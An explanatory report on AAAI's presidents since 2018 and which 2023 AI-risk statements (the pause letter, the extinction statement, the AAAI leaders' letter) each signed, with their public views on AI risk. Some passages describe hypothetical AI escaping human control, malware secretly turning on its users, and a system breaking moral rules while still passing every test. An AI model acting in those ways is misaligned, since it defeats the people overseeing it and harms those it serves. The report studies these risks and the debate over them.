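# AAAI presidents since 2018 and the 2023 statements on AI risk: Gil, Selman, Rossi and Smith

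## What is AAAI, and who has led it since 2018?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society of AI researchers. It was founded in 1979 and was called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence until 2007. Its presidents since 2018 have been Yolanda Gil, Bart Selman, Francesca Rossi and Stephen Smith. In that time the risks of AI went from a specialist topic to a public argument, and in the spring of 2023 researchers signed three statements about them. In an open letter (the pause letter), the Future of Life Institute asked for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety published a single sentence on extinction (the extinction statement). The third was a letter on managing AI's progress and risks, by 19 people who had led AAAI or were about to (the AAAI leaders' letter).

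We need to know what AAAI is and how its presidents get the job to judge how much we can infer about AI researchers in general from a president's signature on such a statement.

### The society and its members

AAAI is a nonprofit corporation under California law. Under its bylaws, its purpose is to promote "research in, and responsible use of, artificial intelligence". Its current mission statement is "Advance and integrate safe and responsible AI to benefit society."

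AAAI's members are individuals, so no company or university has a vote. Anyone who meets the qualifications set by the Executive Council, the society's governing board, can apply and pay dues. Students can join too, but only regular members vote. AAAI had more than 4,000 members in 2016, according to *Yolanda Gil to Lead AAAI* (2016), a notice from USC Viterbi, the engineering school where Gil works.

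A survey for the presidential panel that Rossi convened in 2024 gives a rough idea of who AAAI's members are. Of the 475 people who answered, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth were students. North America accounted for 53% of respondents, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. People chose whether to answer, so the shares for the whole membership could be somewhat different.

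AAAI mostly does the ordinary work of a scientific society. It runs the annual AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence and smaller meetings, including one on AI, ethics and society held jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery. It publishes conference proceedings and a quarterly, *AI Magazine*, and supported 14 professional journals as of 2016, according to USC Viterbi. AAAI's *Awards and Recognitions* lists fellowships for senior researchers, prizes for papers and teaching, and an award for AI that benefits humanity.

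Policy work is a smaller part of what AAAI does. It wrote reports for US policymakers in 1994 and 1995, and still counts outreach to governments among its activities. Selman now heads its work on US policy with Laura Hiatt of the Naval Research Laboratory. As a tax-exempt charity, AAAI cannot campaign for or against election candidates, and trying to influence legislation cannot be a substantial part of its work. It can publish advice on AI policy, but it could not become a lobbying group for or against an AI pause.

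### How a president gets the job

AAAI members elect a president-elect, who automatically becomes president after two years. The president serves for two years, then spends two more as past president.

The Nominating Committee, made up of the past president, who chairs it, and the councilors whose terms are about to end, proposes the candidates. AAAI asks members for suggestions every year, but the bylaws require the committee to name only one candidate for president-elect, so the election can be uncontested. The bylaws provide for members to add names to the ballot by petition only in elections of councilors. Ballots go out at least 45 days before the annual meeting, and each regular member has one vote for president-elect.

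Members elect each president two years before the term begins. They elected Gil in 2016 and Smith in 2022, and the sequence of posts implies that they elected Selman in 2018 and Rossi in 2020. All four elections came before the pause letter of March 2023, so members could not have based their votes on how the candidates responded to that year's statements.

The sequence also means that successive presidents serve together on the Executive Committee, which handles day-to-day business and consists of the president, president-elect, past president and secretary-treasurer. In the spring of 2023 its members were Rossi, Stephen Smith, Selman and the secretary-treasurer, David E. Smith. Gil had left the committee the previous summer.

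### The four presidents

| | President-elect | President | Past president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolanda Gil | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 | 2020–2022 |
| Bart Selman | 2018–2020 | 2020–2022 | 2022–2025 |
| Francesca Rossi | 2020–2022 | 2022–2025 | since 2025 |
| Stephen Smith | 2022–2025 | since 2025 | |

Gil works at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, which she joined in 1992. She studies how people and computers can share complex work that requires a lot of knowledge, such as analyzing scientific data. Her projects have ranged from cancer biology to ancient climates. She was AAAI's 24th president and the fourth woman to hold the post.

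Selman is a computer scientist at Cornell University who works on automated reasoning. He is best known for fast methods for satisfiability problems, where a program has to decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once.

Rossi works at IBM Research and is IBM's global leader for AI ethics. She was a professor at the University of Padua before joining IBM in 2015. Her technical research is on constraints and preferences, meaning how a program finds a solution that meets a set of requirements, or chooses among options when people want different things.

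Smith is a research professor of robotics at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on planning and scheduling programs, which determine what each part of a large operation should do and when. He joined AAAI's council in 2014 and later chaired its publications committee.

All four became known for work on reasoning, planning and knowledge-based methods, not for training large neural networks, the kind of system the pause letter was about. They are senior researchers with decades in AI, but they mostly do not build those systems.

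As of late November 2026, AAAI listed Smith as president, Rossi as past president and Michael Wooldridge as president-elect. Wooldridge is a professor at Oxford and a founder of research on multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems interact, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Michael Wooldridge FREng*. If Smith serves the usual two years, Wooldridge will take over in early 2027.

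### Why documents from 2023 end Rossi's term in 2024

The AAAI leaders' letter on AAAI's site lists Rossi as "AAAI President, 2022-2024" and Smith as "AAAI President Elect, 2024-2026". Smith was president-elect when he signed, and the dates beside his name are the years he expected to be president.

Smith succeeded Rossi about eight months later than AAAI's July 2022 election notice had indicated. The notice said that Rossi had taken over that month and that Smith would serve two years as president-elect before succeeding her, which implied a handover in July 2024 (AAAI, 2022). But the news site AIhub (2025) still described Rossi as the "outgoing" president at the AAAI conference that closed on March 4, 2025, and she signed the panel's report that month as president for 2022–2025. Smith was in office by June 2025.

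AAAI's list of past officers shows the longer term but doesn't explain it. The councilors' dates suggest that the whole calendar moved. One group of councilors on that list finished in 2023 and the next in 2025, and nobody finished in 2024. The four councilors who started three-year terms in July 2022 would normally have finished in July 2025, but AAAI's list of officers from June 2025 shows them serving through 2026.

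It seems fairly clear that AAAI moved its handovers from July to the annual conference in late winter, though I can't say why. This timing matches the bylaws, which have new officers start at the end of the annual meeting, held during the conference. Rossi probably got her extra months along with everyone else on the council. Her term is also not the only irregular one since two-year terms began in 1985, as Martha Pollack was president only from 2009 to 2010.

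### What a president can and cannot do

The president is AAAI's principal executive officer. He or she presides over meetings of the members and the council, can call special meetings, and appoints the secretary-treasurer and the chairs of the standing committees, subject to the council's approval.

The president's power to set up committees matters more for the debate about AI's risks. With the Executive Committee's consent, the president can form a committee to study an issue and make recommendations. This looks like the basis for presidential panels, such as the 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future and Rossi's panel on the future of AI research. For Rossi's panel, 24 researchers covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

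AAAI also invites each president to address the field, traditionally at the annual conference. Selman gave his address in 2022 and spent much of it on AI as an aid to scientific discovery, according to AIhub's *Bart Selman’s presidential address at #AAAI2022* (2022).

The president cannot bind the members to a view. Under the bylaws, the council holds the corporation's powers and acts by majority vote. An act of the members requires approval by a majority of those voting, with a quorum of 5% of regular members or more than 500 of them. The president's signature would therefore not be enough for AAAI to endorse a pause in AI training, for example. The council would have to vote for it, and even that would not make it the members' own decision.

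The presidents have kept this distinction in their joint documents. The 19 signatories of the AAAI leaders' letter wrote as researchers who had served in leadership positions, and added that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their institutions. They also urged "the AAAI and its members" to do more on safety and ethics, which suggests they were not speaking for AAAI. The report of Rossi's panel has a similar notice that its findings are the opinions of the panel's members.

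A president's signature is therefore evidence of one prominent researcher's views, but only weak evidence of the other members' views, because they never voted on the text.

### AI ethics, AI safety and existential risk

People use these terms loosely, and a record on one of them is easy to mistake for a record on another.

AI ethics is work on how AI should treat people, including fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. One problem it addresses is a hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men. Such a program may work just as its developers built it and still be unfair.

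AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control. For example, if a program that reads cancer scans misses a tumor it should have caught, that is a safety problem even if nobody was treated unfairly.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be a non-AI example. For AI, people usually imagine a system much more capable than humans that escapes their control and kills them or permanently shuts them out of decisions. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the source of the extinction statement, puts extinction from AI in the same class of priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

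Ethics and safety overlap a good deal in practice. Suppose the cancer program misses tumors mainly in patients from one ethnic group because its developers had few scans from that group to train it on. That failure is both dangerous and unfair, and better data and separate testing on each group would help with both problems. Existential risk from AI is the most extreme of the harms that safety researchers try to prevent, and most safety problems, like the missed tumors, are far less severe. It also raises an ethical question, since someone has to decide whether it is acceptable to build a technology that carries some chance of killing everyone.

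AAAI tends to group ethics and safety together. The report of Rossi's panel covers both in a single chapter, "AI Ethics & Safety", and the leaders' letter lists safety, reliability, ethics and "societal influences" together. The society's list of standing committees includes an ethics chair, Susan Epstein of Hunter College, but no chair with "safety" in the title. A researcher in this setting can work on AI ethics for years without taking a public position on extinction risk, so a job title or committee seat isn't enough to show what someone thinks about it.

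## Which of the 2023 statements on AI risk did each president sign?

All four presidents signed the AAAI leaders' letter. Selman also signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, and he is the only one of the four with a documented signature on either.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | AAAI leaders' letter (around the start of April 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
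| Yolanda Gil | No signature found | Signed | No signature found |
| Bart Selman | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Francesca Rossi | No signature found | Signed | No signature found |
| Stephen Smith | No signature found | Signed | No signature found |

"No signature found" means only that the name is missing from the lists used for this table. For the extinction statement, the table uses a long copy of the signatory list saved in October 2024. For the pause letter, it uses a selection of about 110 prominent signatories. The full list had 31,810 signatures by August 2026.

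### The pause letter, March 2023

The pause letter is dated March 22, 2023, but the press reported it a week later, on March 29 (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories, probably including Selman, did not help draft it and first heard of it when they were asked to sign.

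The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing systems. The letter also made longer-term requests, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

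The letter's signatories asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate all the jobs, build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilization. The last two are existential risks, though the letter doesn't use the word "extinction". It also doesn't mention bias or privacy, or define "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute later suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, but it didn't propose a number.

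### The AAAI leaders' letter, around the start of April 2023

AAAI's page for the leaders' letter is undated. The best evidence for its date is an article of May 1, 2023, in which The New York Times (2023) placed the letter "several days" after the pause letter. That means the first days of April if counted from March 29, or the end of March if counted from March 22. Either way, the order of the three texts is clear.

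The AAAI leaders asked governments to fund research on large-scale models and on AI's social effects, encourage good risk assessment, regulate applications "insightfully" and stop criminal uses. They asked companies to give university researchers access to corporate models and to share information about their safety and fairness work. They invited civil society groups to give their views on what AI should be for, and they asked AI researchers to do more work on safety and ethics and to reward good work on both.

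They warned of errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, bad actors with new tools, and effects on jobs. They didn't mention a pause, extinction or loss of control. The closest they came was a vague reference to studying AI's "longer-term effects" on people and society. They also named no company or model.

Selman signed both the pause letter and the statement requesting more research on large models. The two are compatible because the pause letter was only about training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a university group could study existing models without doing that.

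According to the terms printed beside the names, everyone who had been AAAI president since 1999 signed the leaders' letter, along with five earlier presidents and Smith, who was next in line. The letter probably had to be fairly mild for all of them to accept it. Because so many signed, we can learn little from the signatures of Gil, Rossi and Smith on this letter about how their views differ from those of other AAAI leaders.

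### The extinction statement, May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, a single 22-word sentence that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by then.

The sentence is addressed to nobody in particular and contains no request for a specific action. It doesn't cover how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is or when it could happen, nor does it mention bias, jobs or any other harm. The Center for AI Safety said it published something so short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts see how many others shared that concern.

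The statement proposes no specific policy, so people who disagree about policy can all sign it. A researcher could think extinction from AI deserves attention and still consider a six-month pause useless. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is silly could also want a pause because of misinformation and job losses.

### How the organizers checked the names

False signatures were a bigger problem for the pause letter than for the other statements. Anyone could ask to add a name, and someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it. Some people then found their names on the list although they had not signed, and the institute described some of these additions as malicious. By March 31 it had improved its checks, and it said that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine.

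Selman's signature is reliable by this standard. The institute's PDF of the letter lists him third in a selection of the most prominent signatories, after Bengio and Russell. The PDF was created on May 5, five weeks after the problem came to light. The institute's assurance covered only the top of the list, so a name thousands of places down would need separate confirmation. The letter's page still has a contact address for people whose names appear there by mistake.

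The PDF is weaker evidence about the other three presidents, because it lists less than half a percent of the 27,565 signatures collected by the time the institute created it. But the selection wasn't random. The institute described Selman as a past president of AAAI, and it included assistant professors and a children's book author. If Rossi, AAAI's sitting president, had signed, the institute would probably have wanted to include her. The absence of her name is therefore moderate evidence that she hadn't signed by May 2023, and much the same is true of Gil and Smith.

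The organizers verified each signatory of the extinction statement through email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The October 2024 copy of the list has several hundred names, including Selman's but not Gil's, Rossi's or Smith's. The copy ends in a "Show More" button, so it may not show every name.

A later copy of the same Center for AI Safety page, from January 2026, displayed only 50 signatories. Selman wasn't among them, although he had signed, so a name's absence from that version doesn't show that the person never signed.

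AAAI published no procedure for checking signatures on the leaders' letter, but errors were less likely. The letter has a fixed list of 19 signatories on the society's own website, and three of them sat on its Executive Committee at the time.

### What a signature or its absence shows

People may be missing from a list because nobody asked them, because they never got round to signing, because they shared the concern but disagreed with the remedy, or for reasons unrelated to the text. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, didn't sign the pause letter, and in April 2023 someone could easily have mistaken his silence for a lack of concern. He told The New York Times that he hadn't wanted to criticize Google or other companies publicly until he had quit his job at Google. By the end of May he had left, and his name was first on the extinction statement.

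We would call a refusal to sign documented only if the person or the organizer had reported it. Rossi has argued against restricting research, which makes it less likely that she would have signed the pause letter but doesn't show that anyone asked her to.

Signing the pause letter did not always mean agreeing with all of it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, got 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of those who replied had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

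This was a student project with a small, self-selected sample, so its proportions may not hold for early signatories in general. But it is enough to show that a person could sign the letter without agreeing with all of it. The extinction statement is a better guide to what Selman thinks about extinction because it is only one sentence long.

### Did the AAAI leaders' letter or IBM keep presidents from signing?

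Signing the AAAI leaders' letter didn't commit anyone to rejecting the more dramatic texts, though some signatories may have seen it as a moderate alternative for researchers who did. Selman and two other former AAAI presidents, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, signed both the letter and the extinction statement. The letter's other 16 signatories are not on the October 2024 list.

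IBM, which employs Rossi and sells AI to businesses, didn't stop all its staff from signing. Grady Booch signed the pause letter as an IBM Fellow, and Elliot Nelson of IBM Research and Cheranellore Vasudevan, a senior technical staff member at IBM, signed the extinction statement. A company rule against signing could also explain why Rossi didn't sign, but only if IBM didn't enforce it on everyone.

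This doesn't rule out softer pressure. Outsiders would be much more likely to read a signature as company policy if it came from IBM's head of AI ethics than from a research scientist. But Microsoft's chief scientific officer (Horvitz) and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, both signed the extinction statement, so a senior corporate post didn't always stop people from signing. An employer's interest in selling AI also doesn't help explain Gil or Smith, who both work at universities.

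### Was the AAAI leaders' letter a warning?

The New York Times described the leaders' letter as "warning of the risks of AI" directly after a sentence about the pause letter, so a reader would naturally take the two as part of the same alarm. Sara Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, an article for MIT's business school, described the leaders' letter as a call for collaboration on AI's promise and risks. The signatories promised "a balanced perspective".

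Brown's description is the most accurate. The letter lists the risks in one sentence, and the next sentence is about researchers working hard to fix them. A full paragraph on benefits, from cancer screening to protein structures, comes before the list. The signatories expected AI to be "increasingly game-changing" in healthcare, climate, education and engineering. They also suggested using AI to oversee AI.

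It is fair to call the statement "balanced" if that means it covers both benefits and risks, though its tone is more hopeful than worried. AAAI made it sound slightly more hopeful still in a short notice on its website, which changed the goal from letting society "shape the future of AI" to letting it "reap the great promise of AI". Calling the statement a "warning" isn't exactly false, but it would give readers a poor idea of what Gil, Rossi and Smith signed.

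### Criticism of the other two texts

The main criticism of the pause letter was that it drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, argued that a focus on hypothetical long-term risks distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". According to the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she thought the letter missed the market power of Google and Microsoft, the threat to creative workers and the companies' exaggerated claims. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four of the researchers whose work the letter cited also expressed concern about it.

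The institute replied that it also cared about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and environmental damage. It called these and the longer-term risks "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. It answered the charge of hype by saying that it might be wrong to expect AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) sooner than many had thought, but that the stakes were too high to ignore the possibility.

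This defends the institute well but the letter only partly. Myers West was a little unfair about jobs, since the signatories did ask about automating them. Several of their requests, such as liability and auditing, would also apply to present-day harms. But someone who read only the letter wouldn't learn that AI systems can discriminate.

Another objection was that labs wouldn't stop, and they didn't. Six months later the work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, was by then hoping instead that an international summit in Britain would help slow AI down. Axios judged that the letter had helped normalize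 expressing deep fears about AI, which is closer to what many of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees had wanted from it.

Critics of the extinction statement repeated the charges of hype and distraction and added one about motives. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative AI, reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained that some leading signatories ran companies that could have paused. It also quotes the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, who called the statement "openly regulatory interference". The paper groups the extinction statement with the pause letter as "the Pause letters", although the extinction statement doesn't call for a pause. Whittaker's point fits the extinction statement better, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

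Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, answered the distraction charge by listing bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponization as urgent risks (Michigan Public, 2023). In the press release, he also asked governments and industry to confront extinction risk while they dealt with immediate risks. He explained the executives' reasons for signing differently. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, he described the statement as a "coming out" for industry leaders and called it a misconception that only a handful of people in AI held such fears.

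Hendrycks may well be right that the executives were sincere, but that doesn't answer Whittaker's objection. If they believed the risk was comparable to that of nuclear war, it was reasonable to ask why they kept building AI. The question has much less force for an academic like Selman, who didn't run a frontier lab.

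## What have Selman, Gil and Smith said about AI's risks?

Selman has said far more about AI's risks than Gil or Smith. He takes existential risk from AI seriously and wants research on it, though he is also very optimistic about what AI could do for people. Gil has mostly written about how AI could improve science. Smith named misinformation as an immediate concern in a 2026 interview. Neither Gil nor Smith seems to have taken a public position on the risk of human extinction from AI.

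### The 2008–09 panel that Selman co-chaired

Selman's public record on AI's risks starts with the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, whose members mostly thought the worries were overblown. Eric Horvitz commissioned the panel in 2008, when he was AAAI's president. AAAI's page on it lists 25 members and names Horvitz and Selman as co-chairs. The panel's task included responding to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines. AI was beginning to enter real-world use at the time, and Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, recalls feeling that researchers had a responsibility to understand its effects on society.

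The panel worked in three subgroups. One examined the pace of progress and the loss of control, and another looked at nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal use. The third considered ethical and legal questions, such as who should pay when an autonomous system makes a mistake nobody foresaw.

After months of emails and calls, members met at Asilomar in California on February 21–22, 2009. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, and the chairs liked the symbolism. The biologists had recently halted some of their experiments, but the AI researchers saw no such urgency, and many found progress in their field disappointingly slow.

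In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about a large-scale loss of control. The panelists were equally doubtful about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Still, the panelists agreed that it would be useful to study how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, so that they would do fewer unexpected things. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, to make its likelihood easier to estimate.

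The panel took deliberate misuse more seriously. It described malware that could learn about a person for a long time and then secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such case, but they recommended working on defenses before criminals tried it.

The interim report summarizes a group's opinion, so it may not always reflect Selman's own view. The page on AAAI's site links to the chairs' report and some briefing slides but to no final report, so the panel probably never issued one. According to Horvitz, the meeting led to Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which brings experts together every five years to assess the field. Lucy Smith (2026) noted in *AIhub monthly digest* that the study released its latest report in November 2026.

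### How Selman came to see the risk as more pressing

About five years after the panel, Selman gave a talk on why "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason he gives in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, is that machines were starting to see and hear. For decades researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that the machine would get information about its surroundings from something else. Once perception worked, robots could use all those methods. He also mentioned unprecedented commercial investment and the success of neural networks, which many researchers had given up on.

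Selman was less sure what to do about the risks. The biologists of 1975 could make their work much safer by containing experiments and banning a few. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars need autonomy too. He preferred to build in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behavior or a separate AI program to monitor it while it runs.

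In 2016 Selman and his Cornell colleague Joseph Halpern became co-principal investigators of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research effort based at Berkeley that studies value alignment, or making an AI system's decisions agree with human values. Selman said that if people structure machines' decisions properly, "the horrors we've seen in the movies won't happen" (Steele, 2016, *Teaching human values to artificial intelligences*).

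Selman argues in a short profile, the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman*, that we should devote some research to guarding against existential risks because AI's capabilities are increasing rapidly and "we cannot fully understand the future path of AI". His most relevant work is on the safety and interpretability of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

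Someone could accept this argument even if they thought a catastrophe was very unlikely, as long as the research costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Most of the 2009 panel could probably have accepted it too. But it leaves open how much to spend and whether research would be enough.

### Selman's 2021 interview

Selman explained his views at greatest length in May 2021, while he was AAAI's president, in the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*. He said that existential risk from AI could become a legitimate threat, but that he didn't know how soon. He expected more practical problems to come first, such as AI systems that break into computer networks. He said the 2008–09 panel had been right that worrying about alignment was premature at the time, because AI was still an academic field, but that companies' investments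 had since made the questions real.

He guessed that AGI was 20 to 25 years away, or sometime in the 2040s. He wasn't confident, and said he had learned never to claim that deep learning can't do something, because a few years later it can. He gave the interview before ChatGPT came out, so he may well expect AGI sooner now.

Selman's best illustration of the alignment problem came from his own research on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. Traditional planning programs could find solutions of about 100 pushes. His group trained a neural network that solved puzzles needing 1,500 to 2,000. When they examined what it had learned, they found that it had no concept of a corner. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, which human players realize within a minute or so. The network avoided a corner only if its training had included a box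 getting stuck there.

So a system can be far better than people at a task and still lack knowledge that everyone would assume it had. Selman agreed with his interviewer, Lucas Perry, that a system might likewise break a moral rule and still pass every test. I think the example is better evidence of missing knowledge than of conflicting values, since the researchers wanted the network to solve the Sokoban puzzle. But missing knowledge would still be dangerous in a more powerful system.

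Selman also thought alignment researchers sometimes gloss over the question of whose values a system should follow. He had expected people to agree about basic values like equality and was surprised by how much they disagreed.

His main fear about alignment was that AI systems might become so useful and profitable that companies would push the problem into the background. He saw a warning in social networks, where fairly simple programs promote whatever keeps people watching, including fake news. The companies make money from this, so a better algorithm alone won't fix it. He thought regulation might be necessary where harmful behavior is profitable, and that self-regulation could work for products like self-driving cars, which nobody will buy if they seem unsafe.

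He called the concentration of AI's benefits in a few hands the biggest short-term risk. His worst case involved lethal autonomous weapons, which he thought could be as bad as nuclear weapons and might wipe out humanity. He supported treaties to limit autonomous weapons and liked the principle that a human should always make the decision to kill, but he pointed out that a defensive system may have only a fraction of a second to react.

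Perry pressed him hardest on international competition. Selman wanted the United States and China to share AI research, partly so that more people could examine each system for problems. Perry objected that sharing would speed up AGI and could help malicious users. Selman granted this but still thought openness was safer overall. Perry then asked why anyone would share a system that could make every later discovery by itself. Selman answered that science has no endpoint, and that even a country with the best AI would have to reckon with others' nuclear weapons. His answer gives a leading country a reason to be careful but little reason to share.

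He ended by worrying that the risks might so overwhelm people that they would decide not to develop AI's benefits. He wanted to pursue those benefits and "manage the risk while doing so". His signing of the pause letter two years later seems a little at odds with this, although the letter left most AI work free to continue.

His later statements are shorter. In the abstract of his 2022 presidential address, published by AAAI, he proposed combining learning from data with stored knowledge and human feedback to get "human-aligned intelligent systems". AIhub's account of the talk doesn't mention existential risk. In *The State of AI*, a set of slides from May 2024, Selman (2024) noted that companies held the best models and argued that universities needed access to comparable resources to develop "robust, reliable, fair, and safe AI". The program for AAAI's annual conference in January 2026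 lists him on a panel whose topics included AGI and AI's risks, but doesn't record what he said (AAAI, 2025).

### Gil on AI in science

In her presidential address in New York in February 2020, Gil asked whether AI would one day write scientific papers. She thought it would, perhaps sooner than people expected. The published version, *Will AI write scientific papers in the future?*, argues that science needs AI because scientists make errors, have biases and describe their methods too briefly for others to repeat them.

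Her most detailed evidence came from DISK, a program that takes a hypothesis, finds data to test it, runs the analysis and revises the hypothesis. Her team used it to repeat a 2014 study that discovered a fifth subtype of colon cancer. DISK found the same subtype, but its results for the proteins and protein fragments in patients' tumors differed from the original by 10%. The original researchers had applied filters that they hadn't mentioned in their paper, and adding those filters halved the difference. When the team tried other standard ways of searching for the fragments, the proteins identified differed by 35%.

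The main finding held up, but readers of the 2014 paper could not have known how much the details depended on the choice of method. We can't tell from this one study how common the problem is.

Gil expected AI to reproduce published articles first, then work as a research assistant and partner, and finally become a co-author. Her published address gives no dates, but in the talk she expected AI to reproduce articles by 2030, assist with research by 2035 and co-author papers by 2040, according to AIhub's *Will AI write the scientific papers of the future?* (2020).

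AI has already gone beyond what Gil expected of an assistant in 2035. In an abstract for AAAI's 2026 conference, Isabelle Guyon of Google described AI agents that draw new hypotheses from the literature, design experiments to test them and can manage a research project from start to finish (AAAI). Whether to call such a system a co-author now depends mostly on who deserves credit.

In her address, Gil mainly discussed harms from bad science done by people. She also proposed seven principles for AI systems that work with scientists. Under the one on ethics, a system should recognize and convey its uncertainty and limits. This matters for everyday safety because a researcher who trusts an overconfident program could publish a false result about a drug. She didn't discuss misuse or loss of control.

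Gil also didn't think AI should simply replace scientists. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because he accidentally left a culture plate open, and a more systematic researcher might have missed it. Guyon warned that AI could copy scientists' biases and their habit of picking out good-looking results. If so, AI would fix less of what Gil complained about than she hoped.

Gil didn't change the message much in the next few years. Slides from a December 2022 talk (Gil, 2022) cover the same steps and list benefits such as accurate reporting and easier updates.

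### The 2019 roadmap and Gil's later roles

Gil and Selman also led a 20-year roadmap for AI research in the United States, published in August 2019 with input from more than 100 researchers. It was meant to guide government spending. In the 2021 interview, Selman said a key proposal was a national AI infrastructure, with shared data and computing power, so that AI research wouldn't be concentrated in a few big companies.

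Selman's 2024 slides introduce the roadmap and then list outstanding challenges, one of which is to give particular attention to "AI ethics and interpretability, and human-compatibility". Interpretability means being able to tell why a system did what it did. Both leaders, then, treated ethics and safety as subjects for more research, much as they did when they signed the AAAI leaders' letter in 2023.

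Gil now co-chairs Stanford's AI Index, an annual assessment of AI's capabilities and influence. The Index began as a project of the One Hundred Year Study, which grew out of the panel that Selman co-chaired. In 2024 President Biden appointed Gil to the National Science Board for six years. These posts give her some influence over what policymakers know about AI, but they don't indicate how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

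### Smith's views, and what AAAI did during his presidency

Smith has the least on record about AI's risks of the three. The program for January 2026, the first annual conference of his presidency, lists no presidential address. Instead, he moderated the panel on AI's future, with Selman, Horvitz and two other former presidents. He may give an address at the next conference, which AAAI will hold in Montréal on February 16–23, 2027.

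The best source for his opinions is an interview he gave to the Chinese news agency Xinhua at the Singapore conference. He told Shu, Zhao and colleagues, in *AI needs lifelong learning, says senior expert*, that AGI is "not around the corner". His main reason was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, stop learning once their developers finish training them. Fine-tuning can adjust how they behave, but he said it doesn't expand their knowledge in new directions and can disrupt what already works.

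He also said that these models capture correlations but not causes, so they can't really plan by working out what would happen if they took some action. Some big companies thought they could fix this with tweaks, but he doubted it. He had more hope for robots, which can learn about cause and effect by trying things out, like a child with building blocks.

His point that models don't learn continually was fair for most systems at the time. The claim about planning was more debatable, and it is hard to defend now that AI agents regularly finish long tasks that require a lot of planning.

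Smith raised AI-generated misinformation and "altered reality" as more immediate concerns and called for "appropriate guardrails", though the article gives no details of them. Some of his lab's work is also relevant to safety in the ordinary sense, since one of his students is developing self-driving cars that share sensor data, so that a car can receive warnings about pedestrians its own sensors can't detect.

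He doesn't seem to have said anything publicly about extinction or loss of control. We shouldn't guess his position from his doubts about AGI, because someone can think AGI is decades away and still worry about it a great deal.

AAAI has done more about AI's risks than its president has said about them. Its 2026 conference had special tracks for papers on AI alignment and on AI for social impact. In 2021 Selman said he hadn't personally seen any papers on existential risk at AAAI but would welcome them, and the alignment track is an obvious place for such papers. The society also piloted AI-assisted peer review for the conference, held a panel about it and published ethical guidelines for reviewers.

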